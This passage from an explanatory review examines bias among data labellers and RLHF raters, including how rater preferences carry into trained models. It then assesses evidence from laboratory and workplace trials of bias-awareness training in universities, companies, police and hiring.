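Labellers' stated beliefs can predict their ratings quite well. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing, and five were harmless but written in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The labellers also completed questionnaires, including one on racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists.

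People with higher scores for racist beliefs gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings for racism (a correlation of −0.57), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.44). Both correlations are much stronger than the one of about 0.10 between implicit bias scores and behaviour. One reason is that the questionnaire and the task overlap. Somebody who denies racial inequality on the questionnaire will probably see little wrong with a post that dismisses anti-Black racism.

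The results for African American English were much weaker. Labellers' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating posts in the dialect as racist. Black and White labellers didn't differ detectably in how offensive they found these posts, although the researchers had expected White labellers to find them more offensive. Recruiting more Black labellers might therefore do less than hoped to stop a filter from flagging the dialect. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting labellers who speak it, or who understand that its vocabulary isn't inherently toxic.

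A second study, with 173 labellers and 571 posts, was closer to how companies collect labels. Labellers who scored higher for racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but political views were no longer clearly linked to those ratings. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of labellers high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of labellers low in them. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this comparison a pilot.

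### Bias that comes from the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, measured how closely crowdworkers follow the examples in their instructions. They studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of which consist of questions that crowdworkers wrote. The instructions contained about eight examples on average. In a typical dataset, about 73% of the examples shared one word pattern, which also appeared in about 61% of what the workers produced. For questions about how long events last, every example used the words "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

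To check whether "how long" is just the natural way to ask, the team compared questions written with and without examples for two of the datasets. The patterns were much rarer without examples, which supports the view of Miceli and colleagues that some bias comes from the people who direct the labellers.

The patterns also affected models. Smaller models trained only on questions with the dominant pattern scored an average of 55.9 on new questions with that pattern and 42.2 on other questions. For larger models, the scores were 54.5 and 50. Since the test questions came from the same instructions, a good test score could partly reflect familiarity with the pattern. Similarly, a test may not reveal a fault that its labels share with the training data.

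These were patterns of wording, not biases about social groups, and the workers were writing questions rather than judging people. But the same thing could plausibly happen with social bias. If all of a guideline's examples of aggressive comments are in one dialect, labellers may learn to associate that dialect with aggression.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Judging facts, judging norms*, that people label the same things differently depending on whether they are answering a factual question or judging whether something breaks a rule. For example, a labeller might agree that a post contains an insult but not that it breaks a rule against insults, perhaps because two friends are joking. A model trained on the factual answers and then used to enforce the rule would make errors that no labeller made.

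Labellers may also hide their own opinions. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the client wants, because disagreeing could cost them money. Many labellers now only check machine-suggested labels, and they tend to accept any that look plausible. Either habit produces high agreement between labellers, but that agreement is weak evidence of what they think.

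### Ratings that train language models

Companies also use people's ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a model's responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

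*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that reward models favour opinions that poorly match those of several demographic groups, and that the models can reward harmful stereotypes. But comparing finished models with public opinion doesn't show whether the raters were responsible. To find out, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different people's ratings.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The participants disagreed on 85% of the responses, and men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. The team then trained seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

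Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's, a statistically clear difference of 0.035 on the study's scale. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' judgements scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' judgements.

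The experiment shows that differences between raters can carry over into a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that White raters taught the models better. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings probably put less pressure on the models to change. The trained models were also scored by GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and its scoring may match some groups' ideas of emotional awareness more closely than others'.

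The way researchers combined the ratings mattered more than which group supplied them:

| What the team did with disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used one rater per response | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative. The last row is weak evidence for this, since discarding every response that raters disagreed about left very little to train on. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer, because both give one label per response, and it also favours averaging, which keeps more of the minority's view.

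Demographic differences don't appear in every task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, and their choices were consistent across all recorded groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant link between labellers' backgrounds and their labels. Even in Ali's study, people within each group disagreed a good deal. So a company that balances its raters by sex and race may still end up with an unusual set of opinions.

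### Why votes can't expose a shared preference

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that a bias common to all raters is invisible in their votes. Suppose responses A and B have qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, and the rater has a bias $\theta$ towards some feature, such as a man's name in the signature. Let $g$ be 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it. The model of voting is

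$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big((q_A + \theta g_A) - (q_B + \theta g_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. If we lower every rater's $\theta$ by 1 and raise the quality of every response with a man's name by 1, all the probabilities stay the same. The votes reveal which raters are more biased than others, but not whether they are all biased or the responses with men's names are really better.

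Training can then exaggerate the preference. If nothing corrects a shared bias of $\theta$, training in the ideal case multiplies the odds that the model uses the favoured name by $e^{\theta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With $\theta = 1$, raters choose the response with the favoured name 73% of the time when two responses are equally good. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a model that started out using both names equally would end up using the favoured one 88% of the time.

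In an experiment with 60 simulated raters whose average bias was about 1, ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96. Ferrara and colleagues' correction removed 81 to 95% of this shift, but someone has to specify the suspect feature in advance and decide how often the model should show it. With real raters, the team tested the correction only on preferences for long and formatted responses, and it removed about half of the extra length. The researchers knew of no public dataset in which identifiable raters had judged responses with gender or race markers, so the result for names comes only from simulation.

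### Inconsistent raters and exhausted raters

Some ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at two existing sets of ratings and found one person who had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person gave the maximum score for harm to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a request that meant the same thing in different words.

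The team then divided 100 raters by how consistently they scored similar prompts. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographics, politics and personality were poor predictors of who was inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily screen these raters out when hiring.

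The flipped judgements show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new majority was right. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and high harm ratings may come partly from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

Raters' judgement might also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If 20% of ratings came from people in this state, and the strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response's overall share of votes would rise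 by three points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't reduce this bias.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 20% and the 15 points are illustrations, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do a related but different job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating responses grows as they see more distressing content, but testing this requires records that only companies hold.

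### When a difference is a bias

Whether a difference between labellers counts as bias depends partly on whether the question has a true answer. The people in Haliburton's portraits had real incomes, so labellers who consistently guess too low for one group are wrong. But people can know all the facts about a joke and still disagree about whether it's offensive. Sap and colleagues use "bias" for both ordinary variation in ratings and harmful patterns such as over-flagging a dialect, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

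Even where there is no true answer, a researcher can check whether a labeller applies her own standard evenly by showing her the same insult aimed at Muslims in one post and at Christians in another. If she calls only one of them hate speech and can't give a relevant reason, she is biased, wherever the line for hate speech ought to be. The first stage of the hate-speech study came close to this test, but it used different posts for each group.

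Other disagreements turn out not to reflect real differences of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The two might agree if the instructions said which was meant. Asking people to rate some items twice would identify raters who have no settled view.

Munir and colleagues argue for preserving disagreement as a signal, since majority voting can erase the judgement of people who understand something the majority doesn't. This seems right for a dialect speaker who knows that a phrase is friendly. But preserving all disagreement also keeps the random scores for "Hello" and the judgement of someone who sees nothing racist in refusing a Black doctor. A company has to decide whose judgement it wants and for what purpose. If it is moderating abuse, it has good reason to give extra weight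 to the people the abuse targets, and it should say so when it describes the data.

Some labels aren't worth collecting, no matter who provides them. Haliburton and colleagues cite an argument that facial-recognition systems perhaps shouldn't be used to predict subjective traits at all. For example, a photograph doesn't show what somebody earns, and a lender who needs to know can ask for a payslip.

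## What bias-awareness training teaches, and what laboratory trials find

A company worried about the judgement of its labellers, recruiters or engineers can send them on a bias-awareness course. *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias* (Devine, Forscher and colleagues, 2012) tested a 45-minute course of this kind on psychology students at the University of Wisconsin, and other researchers have since tested many of its components separately.

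### What a course contains

The students first took an IAT on race. Each then learned from a computer whether their score meant a strong, moderate or slight preference for White or Black people, or no preference. About 90% of the scores showed a preference for White people. The students then watched a narrated slideshow that compared implicit bias to a habit, explained how the test works, and described research linking IAT scores to unequal treatment in health care, hiring and everyday encounters. The course's designers, citing the 2009 meta-analysis, considered the IAT a strong predictor of discrimination, but given the later meta-analyses, an instructor today should describe it as a weaker one.

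The second half taught five strategies. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, a research review, lists the same five. The examples here show how a recruiter might use them.

| Strategy | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognises a stereotyped reaction, asks why it occurred and replaces it | She catches herself doubting that a Black applicant will be punctual, and checks whether anything in the file suggests it |
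| Counter-stereotypic imaging | Pictures in detail somebody who contradicts the stereotype | She thinks of the best Black engineer she has worked with |
| Individuation | Looks for specific facts about the person | She reads the work sample before forming an opinion |
| Perspective taking | Imagines being a member of the group | She pictures herself answering her own interview questions as the applicant |
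| Contact | Seeks out friendly encounters with members of the group | She joins a mentoring scheme |

The students also had to think of situations in their own lives where they could use each strategy.

### The theory behind it

Devine's team argues that people can break the habit of bias through awareness, concern and practice. To do so, a person must first learn that bias exists, then accept that she has it, want to correct it, notice when it could affect a decision, and have another response ready.

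People can fail at any step in this chain. If 80% of those who reach each step complete it, only about a third complete all five ($0.8^5 = 0.33$). They also have to repeat the last two steps for each decision. A recruiter who reads 60 applications in an afternoon has to notice the right moment up to 60 times, often when she is tired.

The course could improve decisions in two ways. Practice might gradually weaken the association, which should lower IAT scores. Or the association might stay just as strong while the person learns to override it, which is what Handelsman and Sakraney hoped for in the White House fact sheet. A trial that measures only IAT scores could miss the second effect.

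### Two trials of the same course

Devine and colleagues randomly assigned 53 students to the course and 38 to a control group. The control students only took the IAT and learned their scores. Both groups took the test again four and eight weeks later.

| Average IAT score | Before | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Score feedback only | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

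After adjusting for the starting scores, the researchers put the difference at 0.19, or about half a standard deviation. Hearing one's own score wasn't enough to lower it. But some of the difference at four weeks came from an unexpected rise in the control group's scores. The groups were also small for such a noisy test, in which the control students' first and second scores correlated at only 0.33.

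*Breaking the prejudice habit* (Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues, 2017) is a larger follow-up by several of the same researchers, with 292 students who took the IAT every other day for two weeks. Scores fell by 0.011 a day in both groups, or about 0.15 over the two weeks, and the course made no detectable difference. The fall was probably a practice effect. So much practice could have hidden a real benefit, as the researchers suggest, but the 95% interval for the course's extra effect allows a further fall of only about 0.11 over the two weeks, well short of the 0.19 in the original study.

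*Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, which favours habit-breaking courses, describes the lasting fall in implicit bias scores in the first trial as unprecedented and still unmatched. Researchers have tried to lower these scores in hundreds of experiments, and only one small trial has produced a fall that lasted two months, so chance is a fairly likely explanation.

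### Where the chain holds and where it breaks

Both trials also asked students about their beliefs and behaviour, which makes it possible to examine the five steps separately.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. After the course in the 2012 trial, students' agreement that discrimination is a serious problem rose by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, while the control group's didn't change. In the larger trial, the two groups also moved apart by about 0.4 points over two weeks, but half of that came from a decline in the control group, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was zero. Forscher and colleagues call the effect robust, which seems a little strong for their data.

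Accepting one's own bias is harder. Lai and Banaji, in *The psychology of implicit intergroup bias and the prospect of change*, point out that most people believe they already behave mostly as they want to. To measure acceptance, the Wisconsin researchers asked students how they should react in situations such as sitting next to a Black person on a bus, and how they would react. In the first trial, the gap between the two answers grew after the course and six weeks later was still larger than the control group's. In the second trial, the gap grew at first but returned to its starting level within two weeks.

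The 2012 course didn't increase students' motivation to avoid prejudice, but that motivation may already have been high enough. Students in the larger trial averaged 7.3 on a nine-point scale of personal motivation at the start. Employees sent on a course by their manager might start lower, and neither trial shows whether the course would motivate them.

To see whether students noticed bias as it happened, Forscher's team asked them to describe their recent thoughts and conversations about race. Trained students had 2.7 times the odds of mentioning an incident of somebody else acting with bias, and 2.5 times the odds of calling something biased or wrong. The researchers found no such difference in how often students mentioned acting with bias themselves. Getting better at spotting a colleague's bias isn't enough for a recruiter, who has to catch her own reaction to an applicant.

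The last step looks weakest. Trained students reported using the five strategies about nine times in total over two weeks. For each strategy, the most common answer was zero, and total use fell by about 12% a day. Some of the decline may reflect boredom with the survey, since students who reported using a strategy had to describe the occasion. Students who used the strategies more often also didn't generally have lower IAT scores or greater concern. In the first trial, students who said they were likely to use the strategies did have lower scores later, but they were asked right after the course, so their answers may have reflected enthusiasm more than practice.

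Two years later the researchers invited all 292 students to an apparently unrelated survey about the student newspaper. The 77 who finished it read an essay arguing that racial stereotypes are useful. Of those who had taken the course, 79% posted a comment disagreeing, compared with 48% of the control group. This is the most encouraging result from either trial, because it shows a difference in behaviour long after the training. The course made no detectable difference to how far students privately agreed with the essay or how much they gave to a charity that fights racial discrimination. Only 31% of the trained students had agreed to take part, compared with 42% of the control group, so the trained students who came back may have been the more committed ones, although the two groups of returning students had similar scores on the original measures. Objecting to an essay is also weak evidence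 that someone would judge an applicant fairly.

### Rules that nobody experiences as a decision

Even if all five steps worked, they would do little about rules such as the five o'clock faculty meeting. The fourth step applies only when someone reacts to a person and is about to act on that reaction. A head of department who keeps an old timetable isn't reacting to anybody, and neither were CarCorp's staff when they chose a credit score of 500.

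Perspective taking comes closest to helping. If the head of department imagined a junior lecturer's afternoon, she might think of when the day-care centre closes. But something would first have to make her see the timetable as a choice. A different course could teach people to ask whom a rule excludes and where a dataset came from, but it would help only those with the authority to change the rule or the data.

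### A contest to lower IAT scores

Other researchers have tried to change the association directly, usually in a few minutes. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Marini and colleagues, 2014) reports a contest in which teams of researchers tried to bring IAT scores as close as possible to zero. They tested 17 exercises on 17,021 non-Black visitors to the Project Implicit website over four rounds, and could improve their exercises between rounds. An exercise could win only if most people could finish it within five minutes.

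Eight of the 17 lowered scores. These are some of the results, where a positive $d$ means a smaller preference for White people than in the control group:

| What participants did | $d$ |
|---|---|
| Read a story in which a White man attacks them and a Black man rescues them | 0.49 |
| Played a dodgeball game with Black teammates against White opponents who cheated | 0.45 |
| Practised sorting Black faces with good words and White faces with bad ones | 0.40 |
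| Imagined meeting a Black stranger in pleasant circumstances | 0.01 |
| Identified the emotions of Black people and the reasons for them | −0.02 |
| Imagined being a Black person in various situations and wrote about how they felt | −0.04 |

Counter-examples worked and perspective taking didn't, although courses teach both. (The health-care review cites another review that ranked perspective taking above counter-examples.) The successful counter-examples usually linked White people with something bad as well as Black people with something good. When one team showed participants only friendly Black faces, bias scores hardly changed, but they fell once the team added White enemies. An employer could hardly use such material in a course, and it isn't clear that reading about a sadistic White attacker makes anyone fairer.

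The scores may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to attitudes. The researchers who designed the winning story told participants that the next task was supposed to affirm the links between White and bad and between Black and good, and asked them to keep the story in mind while sorting. These participants averaged 0.16 in the final round, compared with 0.42 in the control group. People in a comparison group who tried to fake the test averaged 0.15. No exercise consistently changed the racial preferences that people reported.

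The follow-up study, *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016), tested how long the changes lasted. Its 6,321 participants did one of eight real exercises or a sham one. All nine, including the sham, lowered scores immediately, but none had any effect several hours to several days later. People motivated to avoid prejudice didn't reliably do better.

Implicit associations can shift over longer periods. According to *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, stereotypes and attitudes about race, gender and sexual orientation became more egalitarian over 13 years, while negative attitudes towards elderly and disabled people didn't improve. Nobody knows what caused the change. If people absorb associations from their surroundings, as the bias-of-crowds theory proposes, the effect of a five-minute exercise would wear off once they returned to those surroundings.

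### Whether lower scores change behaviour

A temporary change could still be useful if a recruiter did the exercise just before reading applications, but a lower score would also have to lead to different behaviour. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, which pooled 492 randomised experiments with 87,418 participants. Nearly two-thirds of the samples concerned relations between social groups, and the rest covered topics such as drinking and phobias.

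Experiments often compared different pairs of exercises, so the team used a network meta-analysis, which can estimate differences between exercises that were never tested against each other. If some studies compare exercise A with B, and others compare A with C, the two results together give an estimate for B against C. The most effective exercises lowered scores by between 0.23 and 0.29 standard deviations. These figures may be too high, because statistically non-significant results were only about 0.37 times as common as expected, which suggests that researchers left some unreported.

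Behaviour changed much less. Exercises that directly countered an association reduced biased behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.20. The other kinds of exercise meant to reduce bias had no clear effect on behaviour. In the 63 samples with enough data, the team found no sign that changes in scores led to changes in behaviour.

That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds. In these experiments, scores and behaviour had a correlation of 0.09. Suppose that this correlation is entirely causal, which is generous. An exercise that lowers scores by 0.23 standard deviations would then change behaviour by

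$$0.23 \times 0.09 \approx 0.021$$

standard deviations. If recruiters' ratings of an applicant typically vary by ten points, this is a fifth of a point. Allowing for a test with a reliability of 0.5 doubles it. A trial would need roughly 37,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, so 63 mostly small samples could easily have missed it. Implicit associations may therefore influence behaviour after all. But if the effect is this small, lowering scores for an hour is a poor way to make decisions fairer.

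The meta-analysis has other limits. About 82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students, only 3% involved more than one session, and "behaviour" included what people said they intended to do. The team also excluded procedures that fitted several of its categories, so the results describe single exercises better than whole courses. *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, a systematic review of methods for real-world settings, couldn't identify a reliable method either, and concluded that their current use "cannot be described as evidence-based".

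### Possible side effects

The two Wisconsin trials provide some evidence against the idea that telling people nearly everyone is biased makes stereotyping seem normal, and therefore acceptable. Trained students didn't relax their standards for how they should treat Black people, and in the larger trial they were more likely to call biased behaviour wrong. In Lai's contest, an exercise meant to encourage an egalitarian mindset did raise IAT scores, but in only one of four rounds (0.51, compared with 0.43 in the control group), so the increase was probably due to chance.

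Resentment is harder to rule out. In the 2012 trial, the course didn't worsen students' stated attitudes to Black people, and trained students were no more likely to drop out. But they were earning course credit, and no manager had implied that they were the problem. In the 2019 meta-analysis, six procedures that made people feel threatened, a category that included reminders of death and having to speak before judges, increased biased behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations without changing implicit scores. This is a reason for caution about courses that feel like an accusation, though the comparison is loose because these examples weren't bias courses.

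Earlier research cited by Forscher's team found that people who fear appearing prejudiced may also avoid members of minority groups altogether. The larger trial can't settle whether the course had this effect. The paper describes trained students as more likely to mention conversations with Black people they didn't know well, but it reports an odds ratio of 0.34, which means they were less likely to.

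Finally, a course might leave people too confident in their own fairness. Lai's team cites an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen in which people who had affirmed their objectivity then discriminated more, and a certificate of completion could plausibly have a similar effect. After the Wisconsin course, students at first expected more bias in themselves instead. An instructor could easily undo this by having everyone retake the IAT at the end of the session, because many people would see a lower score and have no way of knowing that it might return to normal the next day.

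## Whether trained people decide differently at work

Most laboratory trials of bias courses measured students' test scores or stated views. An employer needs to know whether a course changes what its staff do, such as whom a manager interviews or whom a police officer searches. A few organisations have let researchers train a randomly chosen group of employees and then check what both trained and untrained staff did in their jobs.

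### An hour-long course at a global company

In early 2017 a large international company invited 10,983 salaried employees to take an online course in inclusive leadership, and 3,016 started it. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, randomly assigned these volunteers to a course on stereotypes or a control course of the same length and style. The control course taught active listening and how to make colleagues feel safe to speak up. The course on stereotypes included an IAT on gender and careers, feedback on the score, and practice at handling realistic workplace situations.

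At the end of the course, trained employees scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than the control group on support for women and on intentions to behave inclusively. They were also more willing to admit that they stereotype as much as other people do, by 0.22 standard deviations. The researchers acknowledge that some employees may have given the answers they thought were expected.

The company then ran three programmes that seemed unrelated to the course. Employees could choose colleagues to mentor informally over coffee, nominate a colleague for an award, and volunteer to spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new recruit. The email asking for phone volunteers described the recruit as a man or a woman at random.

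| Behaviour | Weeks after enrolment closed | Effect of the course | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women nominated for mentoring | 3 | 0.003 more per employee | 0.91 |
| Women nominated for an award | 6 | 0.002 more per employee | 0.69 |
| Preference for talking to a female recruit | 14 | 4.7 percentage points | 0.23 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the course did nothing. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these results comes close. But the estimate for the phone calls is so imprecise (95% interval about −3 to +12 points) that the trial can't rule out a useful effect.

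Some groups did change their behaviour. American women who took the course nominated more women for mentoring, about one extra nomination for every five women who took it, mainly because they used the mentoring programme to meet senior colleagues. Employees from racial minorities nominated more minority colleagues for awards. Chang and colleagues tested many subgroups, so one or two of these results could be due to chance. Even if the results are real, they show people who face bias helping themselves and one another. The course had little effect on the men and White employees whose behaviour such courses usually aim to change.

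### A day of training for the New York police

The New York City Police Department trained its whole force, so there could be no permanent comparison group of untrained officers. The department trained its patrol commands in a partly random order between May 2018 and April 2019. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) compared commands that had taken the one-day course with commands still waiting for it, an approach called a stepped-wedge design. Because more of the later data come from trained commands, the analysis has to account for anything else that changed during the year.

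Officers learned something from the course. Of those surveyed before it, 33% agreed that stereotypes could influence their interactions without their awareness, compared with 55% of those surveyed afterward. In a follow-up survey 2 to 13 months later, 27% said they had frequently tried to use the training in the past month, and 42% said they hadn't tried at all. Only a tenth of the officers replied, so these figures are uncertain.

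The researchers then looked for changes in racial and ethnic disparities in stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and use of force. Very few of the many estimates were statistically significant, and only two of those matched the training's aims. Another significant estimate showed officers using force more often against Black people they had stopped. *Implicit Bias Training for Police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version, covers 14,471 officers and reports no significant effect of any kind. In a 2020 WCLK radio report, Worden called the finding a "null result", which neither proves nor disproves that such training changes behaviour.

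Partway through the trial, in September 2018, officers mostly stopped arresting people for smoking marijuana in public and issued summonses instead. Monthly arrests fell by 10 to 13%, depending on the racial group. The department introduced the policy everywhere at once, so this is a weaker before-and-after comparison. Summonses also fell by about a third when they should have risen, so something else was probably changing too. Still, the same police records show a clear drop in arrests when the rules changed and no effect from a day's training.

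*Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias*, an essay on policing, argues that officers can hardly recognise their own implicit biases, so courses that teach them to correct these biases are unlikely to work. It recommends having officers take fewer of the actions that leave room for bias.

### Two more hopeful trials

Police training may work better when officers practise. Lois James of Washington State University led a trial, in one Californian department, of training that combined classroom teaching with simulator exercises in which officers got immediate feedback. Afterwards, trained officers performed better in body-camera footage and received fewer complaints of discrimination. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Anti bias police training improved performance and reduced discrimination based complaints significantly* describes the effects as small but statistically significant.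 Washington State University's *Test of police implicit bias training shows modest improvement in WSU-led study* calls it the first known evidence that this type of training can improve behaviour. One small study in one department can't show that the simulator caused the improvement, but practice with feedback is a sensible next thing to test.

In the other trial, published in 2015, Carnes and co-authors tested a habit-breaking course like Devine's in university science, engineering and medical departments. They assigned whole departments at random, which makes sense because colleagues talk to each other and choose new professors together. Devine and co-authors later examined the departments' hiring in *A Gender Bias Habit-Breaking Intervention Leads to Increased Hiring of Female Faculty*. The proportion of women among new hires rose by an estimated 18 percentage points in trained departments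 and stayed about the same in the others.

An effect that large would matter a great deal, but the evidence for it is weak. The odds ratio was 2.23 and the p-value just under 0.07, which imply a 95% interval from roughly 0.9 (slightly lower odds of hiring a woman) to 5.3 (about five times the odds). The university had at most 92 departments to study, so collecting more data would require repeating the trial at another university.

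### A seven-minute video before choosing whom to interview

Chilazi, Arslan and colleagues (2025) write in *A research-backed training method that improves hiring outcomes* that "most of the existing research" suggests training hasn't changed who gets hired. They thought the usual format might be the reason. A manager may take a general course in January and not hire anyone until June, when she has forgotten most of it. For *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a much shorter training, delivered closer to the hiring decision.

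The researchers worked with a telecommunications and engineering company with about 100,000 employees. Before anyone knew who would be hiring, they randomly assigned all of its roughly 7,500 managers to one of three groups. When applications for a vacancy were ready to review, managers in one group received an email from senior executives with a link to a seven-minute video. In it, two executives asked them to consider a broad range of skills, write down what their team lacked, and look for applicants who could supply it. The executives also said the company wanted to reflect the diversity of society, and told managers to try to hire somebody with an under-represented background, experience or perspective. A second group got a similar video about building an effective team, with no mention of diversity or inclusion. The control group got no email.

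The main analysis covers 10,433 vacancies that 3,385 managers opened in the second half of 2022. In the table, a "non-national" is an applicant who isn't a citizen of the country where the job is.

| Outcome for a vacancy | Control group | Change with the diversity video | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one woman shortlisted | 24.2% | +3.0 points | 0.008 |
| Woman hired | 16.6% | +1.6 points | 0.100 |
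| At least one non-national shortlisted | 20.1% | +2.7 points | 0.024 |
| Non-national hired | 10.7% | +2.1 points | 0.025 |
| At least one female non-national shortlisted | 7.4% | +2.1 points | 0.007 |
| Female non-national hired | 2.9% | +1.2 points | 0.018 |

The percentages are low partly because unfilled vacancies count as "no". The analysis also includes every manager who was sent the video, whether or not they watched it. This avoids comparing keen managers with uninterested ones.

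These are the best results so far from a large trial of training and hiring, but they have weak points. The researchers had planned to study race but could get data only on nationality, so they hadn't preregistered the nationality analyses. They had planned to adjust for differences between managers and jobs. Without that adjustment, only the last row is statistically significant, and the effect on shortlisting women falls from 3.0 points to 1.6. The hiring of women didn't clearly change. Ericsson's *What does it take to increase the diversity of our hires* describes a very similar experiment with the same consultancy and reports 13% more women hired. If this is the same trial, the published analysis doesn't support that claim.

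The researchers' estimates imply that the company's tracking software recorded only about one manager in six as watching the seven-minute video. If that were right, watching would have raised a manager's chance of shortlisting a woman by almost 20 percentage points, which is hard to believe for such a short video. Arslan and colleagues suspect that the software missed some viewers. The true effect could also be smaller than the estimate.

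### Timing, content and the boss's wishes

The trial gives little support for the idea that training works best just before a decision. Managers received the video only once, for their first vacancy. If timing were crucial, the effect should have faded by the time they filled a second or third job. The video raised the chance of shortlisting a woman by about 2 percentage points for the first vacancy and 5 for later ones, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Arslan and colleagues concede that timing may matter less than they had assumed.

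Unlike an ordinary course, the content concerned one specific decision, included a request for a definite action, and came from people with power over the managers' careers. The trial can't separate the effects of these features. Even the word "diversity" may not have been essential, because the results for the team-effectiveness video mostly fell between those of the other two groups and weren't clearly different from either. The exception was the shortlisting of female non-nationals, where only the diversity video had an effect.

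Authority seems likely to have contributed to the video's effect. In the company's headquarters country, which had 15% of the vacancies, the video raised the hiring of women by 5.8 points and of non-nationals by 10.6. Elsewhere the gains were below one point. Arslan and colleagues suggest that managers near headquarters may conform more, or that the message suited local norms, since the headquarters country has relatively high gender equality.

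If managers were complying with a request, the video may have changed their hiring without making them less biased. Among filled vacancies in the control group, women made up 22% of applicants and got about 25% of the jobs, while non-nationals made up 35% of applicants and got 19% of the jobs. This comparison is rough, because some jobs attract far more applications than others, and foreign applicants may need a visa or lack the local language. But it gives no sign that managers were generally turning women away. The result may satisfy a company that wants a more varied workforce, but a company that wants equally good applicants to have equal chances would need different evidence, such as managers' decisions on matched applications.

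The same problem arises in *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching*, an experiment in which researchers added a note about possible gender bias to the evaluation form. Ratings of female instructors rose by as much as half a point out of five, while ratings of men didn't change. Students may have corrected their own bias, or they may have added points to offset the bias they expected from other students.

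A company could test the effect of timing by sending everyone the same video but choosing at random who gets it a month early. It could test the effect of the presenter's authority by having an executive present one version and an unknown actor another.

### Three decades of company records

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) examined changes in company management over many years, whereas trials last months. It used federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and a survey of the diversity programmes each had adopted. Training was among the least effective programmes for increasing the share of White women, Black women and Black men in management. The broadest gains followed when companies made somebody responsible for progress, for example by appointing a diversity manager or a task force.

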